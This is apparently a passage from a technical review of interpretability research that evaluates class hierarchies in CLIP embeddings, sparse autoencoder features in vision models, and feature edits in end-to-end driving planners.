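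The prompt had a much clearer effect. Adding "a photo of a" raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 tree from 0.46 to 0.67, while direct accuracy barely changed. So the extracted hierarchy depends on the wording of the class names as well as on the network.

Example images can replace the text vectors, but using only a few per class makes the tree less accurate. For ViT-L-14, the tree's accuracy was 0.64 with one image per class and 0.80 with ten, compared with 0.92 with text. All these figures are preliminary because Keser and colleagues tested only ten classes and chose the distance measures and clustering method that worked best, without cross-validation.

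### Writing the parents into the prompt

Keser and colleagues also tested CLIP against an external hierarchy, an existing tree of the CIFAR-10 classes. They named its parent classes once with WordNet and once with GPT-4. Then they put each class's parents in front of its name, as in "animal, pet, cat", and classified the images directly with these prompts. They reasoned that if CLIP's vectors fit the hierarchy, the extra context should not lower accuracy.

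| Network | No parents | Parents from WordNet | Parents from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

CLIP mostly misclassified the classes whose parents had technical names, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". Keser and colleagues conclude that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with these parts of the hierarchies, or doesn't include them.

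A simpler explanation is that the added words make the prompt worse. Changing the parents' names while keeping the same tree raised the accuracy of ViT-B-32 from 0.40 to 0.53. Shared parents also make the prompts of related classes more alike. "Animal, pet, cat" and "animal, pet, dog" differ in one word out of three, so CLIP might confuse cats and dogs more often even if its vectors fitted the hierarchy perfectly.

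Adding the parents from CLIP's own extracted tree to the prompts would be a good control, since those prompts share words in the same way. Keser and colleagues report that this made no difference. But the accuracies they give for it (0.67, 0.85 and 0.92) are the same as those for classification through the tree, so these figures may not come from the longer prompts.

Adding parents from WordNet to CLIP's prompts can even improve its accuracy. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*. They selected the ImageNet photographs on which CLIP's answer was unstable and compared its five most likely classes again, using WordNet parents and subclasses in prompts such as "tusker which is a kind of elephant". Accuracy on all of ImageNet rose from 64.2 to 67.8 per cent. They left out very abstract parents, such as "physical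 entity". They also left out rare words, such as "anthozoan", the parent of sea anemone, because these made the predictions less reliable.

Much of that gain may come from better wording, because it shrank to 0.4 percentage points when Ge and colleagues averaged over 80 prompt templates. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with a general conflict between CLIP and WordNet. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, also used parent classes successfully, by having a language model describe each class based on its place in the hierarchy. On five datasets, CLIP with these descriptions had the best accuracy of the methods compared or was within 0.1 percentage points of it, and its predictions were on average the closest to the right class in the hierarchy.

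Word order may also matter. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put the sentence "This is a photo." in front of image descriptions, once or several times. This made CLIP and similar models worse at matching descriptions with images, although the sentence added no information. Those descriptions were much longer than a class prompt, but the verification prompts have the same weakness because the class name comes last.

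Strange words do not always lower accuracy, though. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports that prompts with random words and characters worked as well as prompts with class descriptions from GPT. A fair test of the hierarchy would therefore compare correct parents with equally common wrong ones in the same position. If "vehicle, cat" did as well as "animal, cat", the loss of accuracy would not be evidence about the hierarchy.

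### Trees with up to 1,000 classes

In a later and larger study, *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (March 2026), Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues extracted trees from 13 image-text models, nine of them versions of CLIP. They built the trees from text vectors, from the average vectors of training images, and from both combined. The table shows averages in per cent.

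| Dataset | Classes | Direct accuracy | Accuracy through the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87 | 82 | 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63 | 35 | 55 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 49 | 22 | 37 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68 | 18 | 26 |

The high fidelity on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to larger sets of classes, partly because every fork has only two branches, which makes the trees deep. The longest path averaged 6 steps for CIFAR-10 and 51 for ImageNet. If classifying an image takes 20 decisions and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the image reaches the right class only 36 per cent of the time. Stopping at a parent class when no child was similar enough helped avoid some wrong decisions on the larger datasets.

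Instead of changing prompts, Schwalbe and colleagues compared the trees with three general ontologies: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. For each group in a tree, they found the most specific ontology class that covers all its members. They then scored each link between a parent and a child by the number of steps, d, between the two ontology classes:

score = min(1, 2/d), or 0 if no path leads from the parent down to the child

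For example, if a tree grouped birds with airplanes, the class covering both might be "physical object". If "bird" were six steps below it, that link would score 2/6 = 0.33. The measure is lenient because a parent's members always include the child's, so in a tree-shaped ontology a path always exists and only its length can lower the score.

Trees from text vectors were slightly more consistent with the ontologies than trees from image vectors, by 0.015 on average, but classification was much better with image vectors. A bigger problem for the original method is that the text tree and the image tree of the same model had little in common. Schwalbe and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, on a scale where 1 means deleting the whole tree and rebuilding it. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 classes score about 0.54. A tree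 from class names is therefore a poor guide to how the same model groups images.

Schwalbe and colleagues also found that direct accuracy correlated negatively with consistency (−0.22 to −0.46), and inferred a trade-off. Differences between the datasets could produce much of this pattern. With text vectors, the models classified only 4 per cent of the CUB birds correctly, but their consistency with SUMO was 0.98, probably because a general ontology places all birds close together. With image vectors on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88 per cent and consistency 0.80. The most accurate of the 13 models on average, a version of Google's SigLIP, was also the most consistent with SUMO and Yago.

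In another experiment, Schwalbe and colleagues trained a small network to shift the vectors towards a tree that fits SUMO, and the accuracy of one CLIP version on CIFAR-10 fell from 95 to 73 per cent. It also fell to 73 per cent when they shifted the vectors to exchange two random classes in the tree. The loss probably comes from the shifting itself, so it is weak evidence for the trade-off.

### Checking CLIP's vectors against WordNet

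A network's vectors can fit a given hierarchy even if clustering doesn't recover it. To fit WordNet, cat, dog, deer and horse must be closer to mammal than ships are, but clustering also involves choosing which two of the four to merge first. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, therefore tested WordNet's hierarchy directly on the ImageNet classes. They represented each class, including parents such as mammal, by the average vector of its images. For each parent, they counted as violations the classes outside its branch that were at least as similar to it as its least similar descendants, ignoring outliers. The table gives the average percentage of violations.

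| Vectors | WordNet hierarchy | Shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| Same network with random weights | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |

Trained CLIP fits WordNet well by this measure. Some of the structure is already in the pixels, perhaps because related things share colours and backgrounds. The figures for images are also somewhat inflated, since a parent's average includes the images of its descendants. This overlap doesn't affect the text vectors, which Nguyen and colleagues computed from the class names. Violations among the text vectors were common with random weights and rare after training, so CLIP must have learned this part of the hierarchy.

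*Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (2024) reports that image-text models were better than earlier methods designed for hierarchies at matching images with texts at several levels of generality, but *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) cites studies in which CLIP did poorly at hierarchical classification. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds classifiers from trees of clustered CLIP image vectors and has a language model name each parent from the list of classes below it. This should prevent names like "meat", but the names reflect what the language model knows about the classes, not what CLIP's vectors have in common.

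Nguyen and colleagues also explain how the text vectors could acquire the hierarchy. People caption a photograph of a labrador as "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so training pulls the vector for "dog" towards the average of the vectors for all dog images. In a simplified model with fixed image vectors, they proved that the text vectors largely inherit the hierarchy in the images. This somewhat supports placing a parent at the mean of its children. In the same model, all concepts that never appear in a caption end up with identical text vectors, whatever their place in the hierarchy. "Non-mammalian vertebrate" is not a common caption, so CLIP may group the animals correctly and still have no useful vector for the phrase.

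## Sparse autoencoder features compared with class hierarchies

Clustering CLIP's vectors yields a tree only for classes chosen beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features from a network's activations without a list of classes. Researchers can check whether any of these features match general classes in an ontology, and whether a feature for dogs is active whenever a feature for poodles is. SAEs often fail the second check because of how researchers train them, so a failure is weak evidence about the network itself.

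### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns x, a layer's activations for one image, into z, a longer list of feature activations. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in the layer's activations, so x̂ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise the loss:

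L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of all feature activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every image. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. A common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest feature activations for each image and sets the rest to zero.

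Because many neurons are polysemantic, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. An SAE with more features than the layer has neurons could give each concept its own feature.

Cammarata questions whether sparse autoencoders are necessary, and would rather study a network's neurons directly than a second model that only approximates the network. One reason is the improved InceptionV1. Another is Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

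### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

The sparsity penalty can damage a hierarchy. Suppose a network represents dogs by a unit vector d and the distinctive look of poodles by a perpendicular unit vector p. An ordinary dog has the activations d, and a poodle has d + p. An SAE with one feature for each direction would reconstruct the poodle with both features active at 1, so the sum in the penalty would be 2.

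Training can lower the loss by turning the poodle feature's direction towards d + p. If that direction also has length 1, the poodle feature alone reconstructs the poodle perfectly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The error is the same and the penalty is smaller, so the dog feature stops activating on poodles.

This failure is called absorption. It is hard to notice by looking at the images that activate the dog feature, because they all show dogs. TopK SAEs have the same problem, because encoding a poodle with one feature instead of two frees one of the k active features to encode something else.

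In this example, the network has a direction for dogs that includes poodles, but the SAE's dog feature does not respond to them. A researcher can check for this by training a linear probe on dogs of other breeds and testing it on poodles. If the probe recognises the poodles, the network represents them as dogs.

### Coverage and height

To compare single features with WordNet, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, proposed two measures. Both start from C, the set of classes on which a feature is active, and h, the lowest class in the hierarchy that includes all of them. Ontological coverage is the share of the classes under h on which the feature is active:

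coverage = |C| / |L(h)|

Here L(h) is the set of classes at the bottom of the hierarchy under h, and the vertical bars denote the number of classes. The second measure, height, is the average number of steps from the classes in C up to h. It indicates how general the match is.

In the traffic ontology, there are five classes at the bottom: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck and bus.

| Feature active on | Lowest common class | Coverage | Height |
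|---|---|---|---|
| car, truck | motor vehicle | 2/3 | 1 |
| car, truck, bus | motor vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| pedestrian, car | road user | 2/5 | 1.5 |
| car | car | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why coverage alone is not enough. A feature active on a single class always scores 1, but it has a height of 0 and provides no evidence of a general category.

Coverage equals the IoU between C and the classes under h, because every class in C is under h by definition. A single stray response can lower it sharply. Suppose a feature is active on all 59 of ImageNet's bird classes and on one kind of ship. The lowest class that includes both birds and ships contains nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so coverage falls from 1 to about 0.06. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend considering both measures together.

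The definition also does not specify when a feature counts as active on a class. A feature that responds to one poodle photograph in fifty may or may not count as active on poodles, depending on the threshold.

### WordNet classes in DINOv2

Olson and colleagues applied the measures to DINOv2, which was trained without labels. They trained one SAE on each of its 40 layers, using 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Each SAE took the layer's class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image, and turned its 1,536 activations into 12,288 features. For comparison, they calculated the coverage of DINOv2's own neurons and of random vectors.

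| Tested | Number | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

SAE features reached a coverage above 0.99 about 80 times as often as random vectors, but only 0.1 per cent of SAE features did so. It isn't clear whether these 479 features include any that are active on a single class, which would trivially score 1.

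At layer 24, most features were active either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, mention one exception, a feature active on seven of the 59 bird species, a coverage of 0.119. Layer 36, the last one they examined in detail, had 90 features that were active on several classes and matched a WordNet category exactly, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays.

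Ninety features are only about 0.7 per cent of the layer's 12,288, but a network doesn't need thousands of features to represent a hierarchy. WordNet has only several hundred general classes above ImageNet's 1,000, so the share of those classes that have a matching feature would be more informative. The share of matching features across all layers is also low, partly because the class token contains almost no information about the image in the early layers, where linear probes could not classify images from it.

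Some of the exact matches were probably easy to achieve. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, the orca and the grey whale, so a feature that responds to just those two matches the whale category exactly. The two look fairly similar and appear in similar surroundings. A feature that covered all 59 kinds of bird, from ostriches to hummingbirds, would be better evidence of a general category.

The comparison with neurons doesn't settle whether SAEs are necessary. Training makes SAE features inactive on most images, whereas an ordinary neuron in a transformer usually has some activation on every image. The neurons' coverage therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Random vectors are also a weak control, because they haven't been trained to be sparse. As with probes, a stricter control would be to train an SAE on the activations of an untrained copy of DINOv2.

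### Seven measures of a feature hierarchy

Coverage tests each feature separately, so it can't show whether a feature for cars and a feature for motor vehicles fit together in a hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for whole hierarchies of features. A parent feature should be more general than its children, and an image that activates a child should also activate the parent. They also require each feature to have a coherent meaning and siblings to resemble each other.

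Their measures don't need labelled images. Meaning is measured by how similar a feature's images are to one another, according to the vectors of the network under study:

M(f) = Σ ã(x) ã(y) sim(x, y) / Σ ã(x) ã(y)

The sums in this monosemanticity score run over pairs of images x and y. The term ã(x) is the feature's activation on x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sim(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the two images' vectors. A feature for poodles should score higher than a feature for animals, because photographs of poodles are more alike.

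The other six measures apply to a parent p and its children. In the table, a is a feature's activation, c is one child, and P is the share of images.

| Measure | What should be true | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical abstractness | The child is more specific than the parent | 1 if M(p) < M(c), otherwise 0 |
| Sibling similarity | The children resemble one another | average cosine similarity between the mean image vectors of pairs of children |
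| Activation implication | An active child comes with an active parent | P(aₚ > 0, given a꜀ > 0) |
| Activation dominance | The parent is at least as active as the child | P(aₚ ≥ a꜀, given that both are active) |
| Refinement frequency | An active parent often comes with an active child | P(at least one child active, given aₚ > 0) |
| Conditional correlation | Parent and children become stronger together | Spearman correlation of aₚ with the highest child activation, on images with an active child |

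Activation implication is the closest counterpart to a rule such as "every car is a motor vehicle". If a car feature is active on 100 images and a motor-vehicle feature is active on 95 of them, the score is 0.95. If the motor-vehicle feature is active on only 40, the score is 0.4, and the car feature has absorbed much of the general one. The reverse implication need not hold, since an image of a truck should activate the motor-vehicle feature but not the car feature.

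The measure has the same loophole as the logical rules for detectors. A parent that is active on every image would score 1 with any child, so a high score is meaningful only if the parent is selective.

If the motor-vehicle feature is at least as strong as the car feature on 19 of the 95 images where both are active, activation dominance is 0.2. If the motor-vehicle feature is active on 400 images and a car or truck feature is active on 160 of these, refinement frequency is 0.4. Refinement frequency need not be close to 1, because some images may show vehicles, such as tractors or trams, for which the SAE has no feature.

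Conditional correlation can reveal a milder form of absorption. If the car feature has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images and the motor-vehicle feature has 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is −1. Activation implication is perfect because the parent, motor vehicle, is active on every image, but its activation falls as the child's rises. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and they call it hard absorption when the parent does not activate at all.

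Activation dominance is harder to interpret, because doubling a feature's activations and halving its direction vector could raise or lower the dominance score without changing the rebuilt activations or what the SAE represents. Grandien and colleagues also point out that a network may reasonably be more certain that an image shows an egg than that it shows a chicken's egg, so they expect dominance to hold on average but not for every image.

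### Hierarchies in six types of SAE

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on photographs from CC3M, a large collection of captioned images:

- a standard TopK SAE
- EWG-SAE, which divides the features into groups with different sparsity penalties
- a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, which must rebuild the activations from its first 96 features, its first 288, and so on
- a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, which must rebuild them with 64 active features, with 128, and so on
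- MP-SAE, which chooses features one at a time to explain whatever the earlier ones have left over
- H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

All had about 6,140 features. They used activations from three networks: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images.

Only H-SAE comes with a ready-made hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90 per cent of the child's total activation. They removed very small groups and parents with more than about 300 children, which were often active on almost everything. The table shows the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, with level 1 at the top.

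| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had hardly anything below the second level, but even the small traffic ontology needs three levels, from road user to motor vehicle to car. About a third of the TopK SAE's features were in its hierarchy, and these scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so ordinary SAE training already produces some sensible groups.

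The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity was the only one with many features at deeper levels. Its parent features were clearly more general than their children at the top, but only slightly more general further down. About 1,700 of its features also had a sibling active on largely the same images, with an IoU above 0.5, so some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates.

Absorption affected all the types of sparse autoencoder that Grandien and colleagues could evaluate. The activation implication scores leave out most of the hard form of absorption, because the 90 per cent rule excludes the affected pairs. If a dog feature is inactive on most poodles, the rule does not count it as the parent of the poodle feature. When the researchers instead linked features by the similarity of their activations, the implication scores were much lower. For MP-SAE, which had no hierarchy under the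 original rule, a parent was active in only 12 per cent of the cases where its child was.

Soft absorption was common even among the linked pairs. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every SAE, but each had many parents that weakened as their children grew stronger. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that less sparse SAEs might be more useful if they had a more consistent hierarchy.

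H-SAE avoided hard absorption by design, since a child feature can be active only when its parent is. But its hierarchy had little meaning. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. The images for one child had nothing obvious in common. The abstractness score was close to zero, so children were almost never more specific than their parents. If an SAE's design guarantees that a child is active only when its parent is, that pattern is not evidence of a class hierarchy.

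The results were similar for all three networks, which suggests that SAE training causes most of the problems. The network can still influence which groups appear. In CLIP, the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had a parent feature for "pool", with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The word "pool" can mean water or a game in CLIP's training captions, but an ontology of objects would not group swimming pools with billiard tables.

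Sibling similarity may miss such a group because it uses CLIP's own vectors, and the shared word "pool" may already have made the vectors for the two kinds of pool similar. A person looking at the images would immediately see that they show two different kinds of pool.

Another parent feature grouped kinds of birds but included angels, probably because of their wings. Its chicken feature had roosters, hens and eggs under it. An egg is not a kind of chicken, but Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow such links. Their definition of a hierarchy also covers specific aspects of a topic, such as a racket under tennis. Under this definition, a feature for legs could be a valid child of a feature for pedestrians, which it could not be in a class hierarchy.

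### Comparing features with human labels

Measures that don't use labels can't confirm that a feature corresponds to a category people recognise. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with two labelled collections, CUB (birds, with 312 properties such as a striped breast) and MS COCO (80 kinds of object). They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

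They treated a feature as present in an image if its activation was above zero and computed the F1 score with each label. Because an SAE may divide one concept among several features, they also allowed small groups of features to match a label together:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the label, with precision counting for more than recall.
2. Set aside the images on which this feature is active.
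3. Choose the feature that best matches the label on the remaining images.
4. Count the concept as present if any chosen feature is active, and stop when another feature no longer raises F1 or the group has three features.

Suppose 200 images show a motor vehicle, 120 of them cars and 80 trucks, and the SAE has one perfect feature for cars and one for trucks. The car feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6 for motor vehicle, so its F1 is 0.75. Together, the two features reach an F1 of 1. Scoring features as a group is useful when absorption has removed part of a general feature, but a perfect group score doesn't show that the SAE has a feature for motor vehicles, because an SAE that has only learned the subclasses can also reach it.

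Larger SAEs, like larger layers, have more chances to match a label, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did. With groups of up to ten features on MS COCO, a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.34 above the untrained SAE when both had 256 features and 0.40 above it when both had 2,048. Taking the ten best individual features gave only 0.08 and 0.16, because many of them added false positives.

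All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations. The networks therefore contained information about the labels that the SAEs had not turned into separate features. This fits the absorption example, in which a probe can still detect a general category even when the SAE's feature for it fails to activate on some members.

A feature may also match a concept because it responds to something that accompanies the concept. One feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including an image with no visible ball. To test for such errors, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one property of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. About 10 per cent of the bird pairs may still have been faulty, judging by a blind check.

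For each pair, they recorded whether the features matched to the changed property switched on or off:

edit score = average change for added properties − average change for removed properties

A group of features counts as +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it does not change. Suppose an edit turns plain breasts into striped ones. If the features for "striped" switch on in 60 per cent of pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50 per cent, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1 out of a possible 2. The maximum is 1 for the scenes, which involve only removals.

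Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. Adding features to trained SAEs often improved their match with the labels but not their edit scores. On CLIP's activations for the birds, TopK SAEs matched the labels best with 2,048 features, but their edit score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Larger SAEs may have more features that happen to match a label without depending on the property itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, although Matryoshka SAEs sometimes kept improving at larger sizes.

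The edits also affected features that should have stayed the same. Averaged over SAE types and sizes, the feature groups for unrelated labels switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases for the scenes and 21 per cent for the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21 per cent is high for an engineer who wants to use a feature as evidence about one particular property. The image generator may have caused some of these changes by altering more than the intended property.

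These tests used flat lists of labels, so they are evidence about which concepts an SAE captures but not about how it arranges them. They could be extended by editing images at different levels of a hierarchy. Replacing a car with a truck, for example, should switch off the car feature but leave a motor-vehicle feature on.

### How far the scores agree

Klotz and colleagues also found that the monosemanticity score hardly differed between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations. This is a problem for two of the seven hierarchy measures, because the abstractness measure uses the same score to test whether a child is more specific than its parent.

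When Grandien and colleagues replaced the SAE features with ImageNet's true classes, the child was more specific than the parent on the abstractness measure in 94 per cent of cases. The measure can therefore order parent and child correctly when both have a clear meaning, but a high average score is not evidence that an SAE's features have clear meanings.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common SAE measures, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and monosemanticity, with a test of whether a feature can be explained in words. A captioning model described each patch of an image. A language model proposed a concept for each feature, based on the patch descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activated it. A language model then used that concept to predict the feature's activations on the patches of ten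 other images. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The researchers validated this score in a user study. The common measures didn't correlate with the score or with one another. But half of the ten test images strongly activated the feature, and Oikarinen and colleagues had found that such samples often fail to expose labels that are too broad. For comparisons with an ontology, it would be better to include many images of neighbouring classes, such as cats and wolves.

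The studies used different methods, but all found that SAEs trained on vision networks contain some features for categories people use, and more than chance would produce. Olson and colleagues found exact matches with WordNet categories, Grandien and colleagues found sensible groups in ordinary TopK SAEs, and Klotz and colleagues found that trained SAEs matched human labels far better than untrained ones. The studies also found that the match is incomplete. A motor-vehicle feature that responds to cars, trucks and buses is good evidence that the network groups them, especially if it also responds to new images of all three. If no such feature turns up, the category may still be present in the activations, and a probe is a better way to look for it.

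## Changing features in driving models to see whether they matter

A feature can be active on every motor vehicle in a dataset and still have no effect on the network's decisions. Freiesleben raises this objection against Network Dissection, which had matched as many as 37 neurons in ResNet to airplanes. In a follow-up study by the same team, removing individual neurons hardly changed overall accuracy. Accuracy on single classes fell by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane neurons would probably do little harm, and counts this as evidence that they don't represent airplanes.

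That inference goes further than the evidence. If 37 neurons carry similar information, removing one leaves 36, so we should expect a small loss even if the network relies heavily on the group. Testing whether it does would require removing all 37 together. But Freiesleben is right that a match with a label is not evidence that the network uses the feature. Several studies from 2026 look for evidence of use in driving models, where changing a feature that matters should change the car's planned path.

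### Removing or adding a feature's contribution

Because an SAE rebuilds a layer's activations as a weighted sum of feature directions, a researcher can edit one feature and leave the others alone. To change its activation from z to z′, the researcher adds the difference to the layer's activations x:

x′ = x + (z′ − z) d

Here d is the feature's direction. Setting z′ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting z′ above z amplifies it. For example, if x = (3, 1, 2), d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and z = 2, removing the feature gives (3, 1, 2) − (1.2, 0, 1.6) = (1.8, 1, 0.4). The later layers then run as usual on x′, and the researcher compares the new output with the original.

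Some researchers instead replace x with the SAE's whole edited reconstruction. This also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error, so the fair comparison is with the unedited reconstruction, not with the original network.

Zero is not always a neutral value either. If a feature's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, the later layers have never received a 0, and their output may change for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with its average over the dataset avoids this problem.

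### What "car ahead" features influence

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied such edits to end-to-end driving models. In these models, a single network turns camera images, the car's own motion and a route command into a planned trajectory. Older systems had separate programs for detecting objects and planning, so engineers could test each one separately.

One of the models, GTRS, predicts how each of many candidate trajectories would score on several criteria, such as progress, collisions, staying in the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Each criterion has its own small output network, called a head. The criteria come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates planned trajectories in recorded traffic.

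Motzkus and Bernhard trained an SAE on the activations just before the heads. GTRS computes these activations separately for every candidate, so a feature can be active for a left turn and inactive for driving straight in the same scene. The SAE they chose had 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and its reconstructions preserved 99.5 per cent of the variance in the activations.

To give the features meanings, they combined several methods:

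- They looked at the scenes that activated a feature most, or in which it contributed most to the prediction.
- They grouped features that were active on similar scenes and named the groups.
- They traced a feature's contribution back to the camera image, which gave a heatmap of the pixels involved.
- They removed an input, such as one camera or the car's speed, and checked which features changed.

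The groups included intersections with lane markings, following other traffic, and driving on straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. In the second model, iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of the features, and the researchers found that the camera had no measurable effect on the prediction.

Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the heatmaps can mislead, for example when a feature stands for lighting or the layout of the whole scene. Another weakness is that they did not score the names against labels on a full dataset. As the tests of neuron labels showed, the images that activate a feature most can't reveal whether its name is too broad. We also don't know how often a "car ahead" feature is active on an empty road.

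They then measured how much each feature influences each head:

influence = average of |f(z) − f(z with the feature set to its mean)|

Here z is the list of feature activations and f(z) is the head's output. For the group of "car ahead" features, they used the ten scenes that activated each feature most.

These features influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights, though one might expect them to influence mainly the heads for collisions and time to collision. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that a close car in front often means an intersection or a red light, and that the model has therefore learned to treat the car as a sign of the light. A human driver may do the same, but a model that relied on this too heavily could miss a red light with no car waiting at it.

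The size of this influence is uncertain. The study shows it as a diagram and includes a link only if it exceeds a set share of the strongest link to the same head, so a weak link can be included if the head hardly responds to any feature. This could well apply to the traffic-light head, which gives the maximum score to every scene without a traffic light. Pairs of scenes with the same car ahead, one with a red light and one without, would show how much the head depends on the light and how much on the car.

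The candidate trajectories provide better evidence for the name "car ahead". When Motzkus and Bernhard replaced the best trajectories with ones likely to hit the car in front, the same features influenced the two collision heads much more strongly. We would expect this from a feature for a car ahead more than from one for busy streets in general.

### Removing three features from GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard also set three features to zero in every scene and measured the performance of the resulting trajectories, where higher values are better. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it.

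| Measure | SAE with all features | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score was also higher than the 0.524 of the original model without an SAE. The features affect driving, but they are not the "car ahead" features, and the study doesn't name a concept for any of them. The result is therefore evidence that editing features can improve a model, but not that the model uses a particular category.

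The drop in progress suggests a simpler explanation for the gains, which is that the edited model drives more cautiously, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. Many different edits might have this effect. The study does not report the obvious comparison, removing three random features with similar activity.

Such a comparison is particularly important because the overall score is sensitive to small changes in the activations. Motzkus and Bernhard tried five SAEs of the same type but different sizes. All five preserved more than 96 per cent of the variance, yet the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 with no features removed. Removing three features raised the score by 0.096, about as much as inserting the worst of these SAEs lowered it (0.106).

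### Editing the image and editing the feature

If a feature represents something that should make a car stop, adding that thing to the image should activate the feature, and activating the feature directly should make the car brake. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested both predictions in a planning model with a single front camera.

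An image editor turned 193 green lights red and added 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians. The researchers kept the car's past motion and route the same, so any change in the features came from the image. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured the change in planned braking. For the features that responded most to the edits, the response and the effect on braking agreed in direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking.

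Gagvani and colleagues describe this alignment as positive but moderate. It is weak evidence that individual features link a red light or a pedestrian to braking. Faulty edits may have lowered the figures, since in one case the editor deleted some parked cars when adding a stop sign.

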